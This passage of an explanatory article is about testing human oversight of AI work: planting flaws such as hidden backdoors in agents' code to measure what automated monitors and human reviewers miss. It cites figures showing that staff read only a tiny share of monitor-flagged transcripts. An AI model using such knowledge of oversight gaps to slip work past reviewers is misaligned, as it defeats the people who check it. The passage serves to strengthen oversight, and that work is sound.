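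A smaller study would measure underreliance much more precisely than overreliance. Suppose each group handles 1,000 cases and the system is wrong in 20 of them. The margin of error for the difference in overreliance would be about 31 percentage points. For underreliance, measured on the other 980 cases, it would be less than 3 points if staff reject about 10% of correct advice. An effective countermeasure could therefore look only harmful, because an employer could learn that it makes staff reject more good advice but would have little chance of learning that it also makes them catch more errors.

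Researchers who plant errors don't have to wait for natural ones, but planting enough of them can still take years. Evans and colleagues planted 50 cancers in nine months, and at that pace it would take almost six years to plant 387. A hospital that planted 50 errors before a change and another 50 after it could measure the difference only to within about 20 percentage points. Several hospitals could share the same planted cases and pool their results, as long as staff at one didn't warn staff at another.

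### Testing the people who review AI work

Companies that develop AI now face this measurement problem in their own work. AI agents write most of their code, other AI systems monitor the agents, and people review a small selection of what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research propose that these companies plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system, and report the share that neither the monitors nor the human reviewers caught. The companies would also plant flawed proposals for decisions that only people may make, such as whether to release a model, and count how many the responsible staff rejected.

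Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors with planted failures. Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's permission experiment came close, but its participants were hired testers supervising a coding agent.

The combined miss rate would be a poor measure of how well staff catch flaws. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If the company planted 1,000 flaws, the monitors flagged them all, and staff chose flagged transcripts at random, staff would see an average of 0.5 planted flaws. Anthropic filters the flagged transcripts before staff read them, so staff would be more likely to see a serious flaw, but the miss rate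 would still depend almost entirely on the software.

To measure how often human reviewers miss flaws, the company would have to plant flaws in the transcripts they read. Five a week would make up a tenth of their reading, which might make them more alert. Even at that rate, collecting 387 planted flaws would take about a year and a half. Roughly the same number of flaws is also needed to estimate a single miss rate to within five percentage points.

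Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that tests with planted flaws plausibly overstate how well people detect real problems, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. A poor score would be more informative than a good one, because reviewers who miss half of the planted flaws when they expect some are unlikely to do better when they expect none.

A good test would also have to include sound work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses signal detection theory to model an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker. In one numerical example, staff working without the checker find 21.5% of errors if they are allowed to wrongly reject 5% of sound work, and 50.6% if they are allowed to reject 20%, even though their skill is the same. A company that planted only flaws could therefore mistake a greater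 willingness to reject work for greater skill.

Gan and Gan also argue for measuring how well people work when the automated checker fails. In their model, an organisation with a very good checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker is running, but it stops paying for practice and finds only 21.5% when the checker first breaks down. With a weaker checker, it keeps its staff in practice and finds 86.8% of errors while the checker is running and 75.0% when it first breaks down. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and do not describe real reviewers, but they show how a company that tested its staff only with the checker running could choose the arrangement that leaves it worse prepared for a breakdown.

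Planted flaws also require an agreed right answer. A hidden backdoor is plainly a flaw, but many of the decisions that AI companies want humans to keep making are about which research to pursue or how to interpret an ambiguous safety result. The analysts in the coin-toss trial made choices of this kind, with no error to catch. For such decisions, a company would learn more by randomly varying its agents' recommendations and recording how often its staff agree with them.
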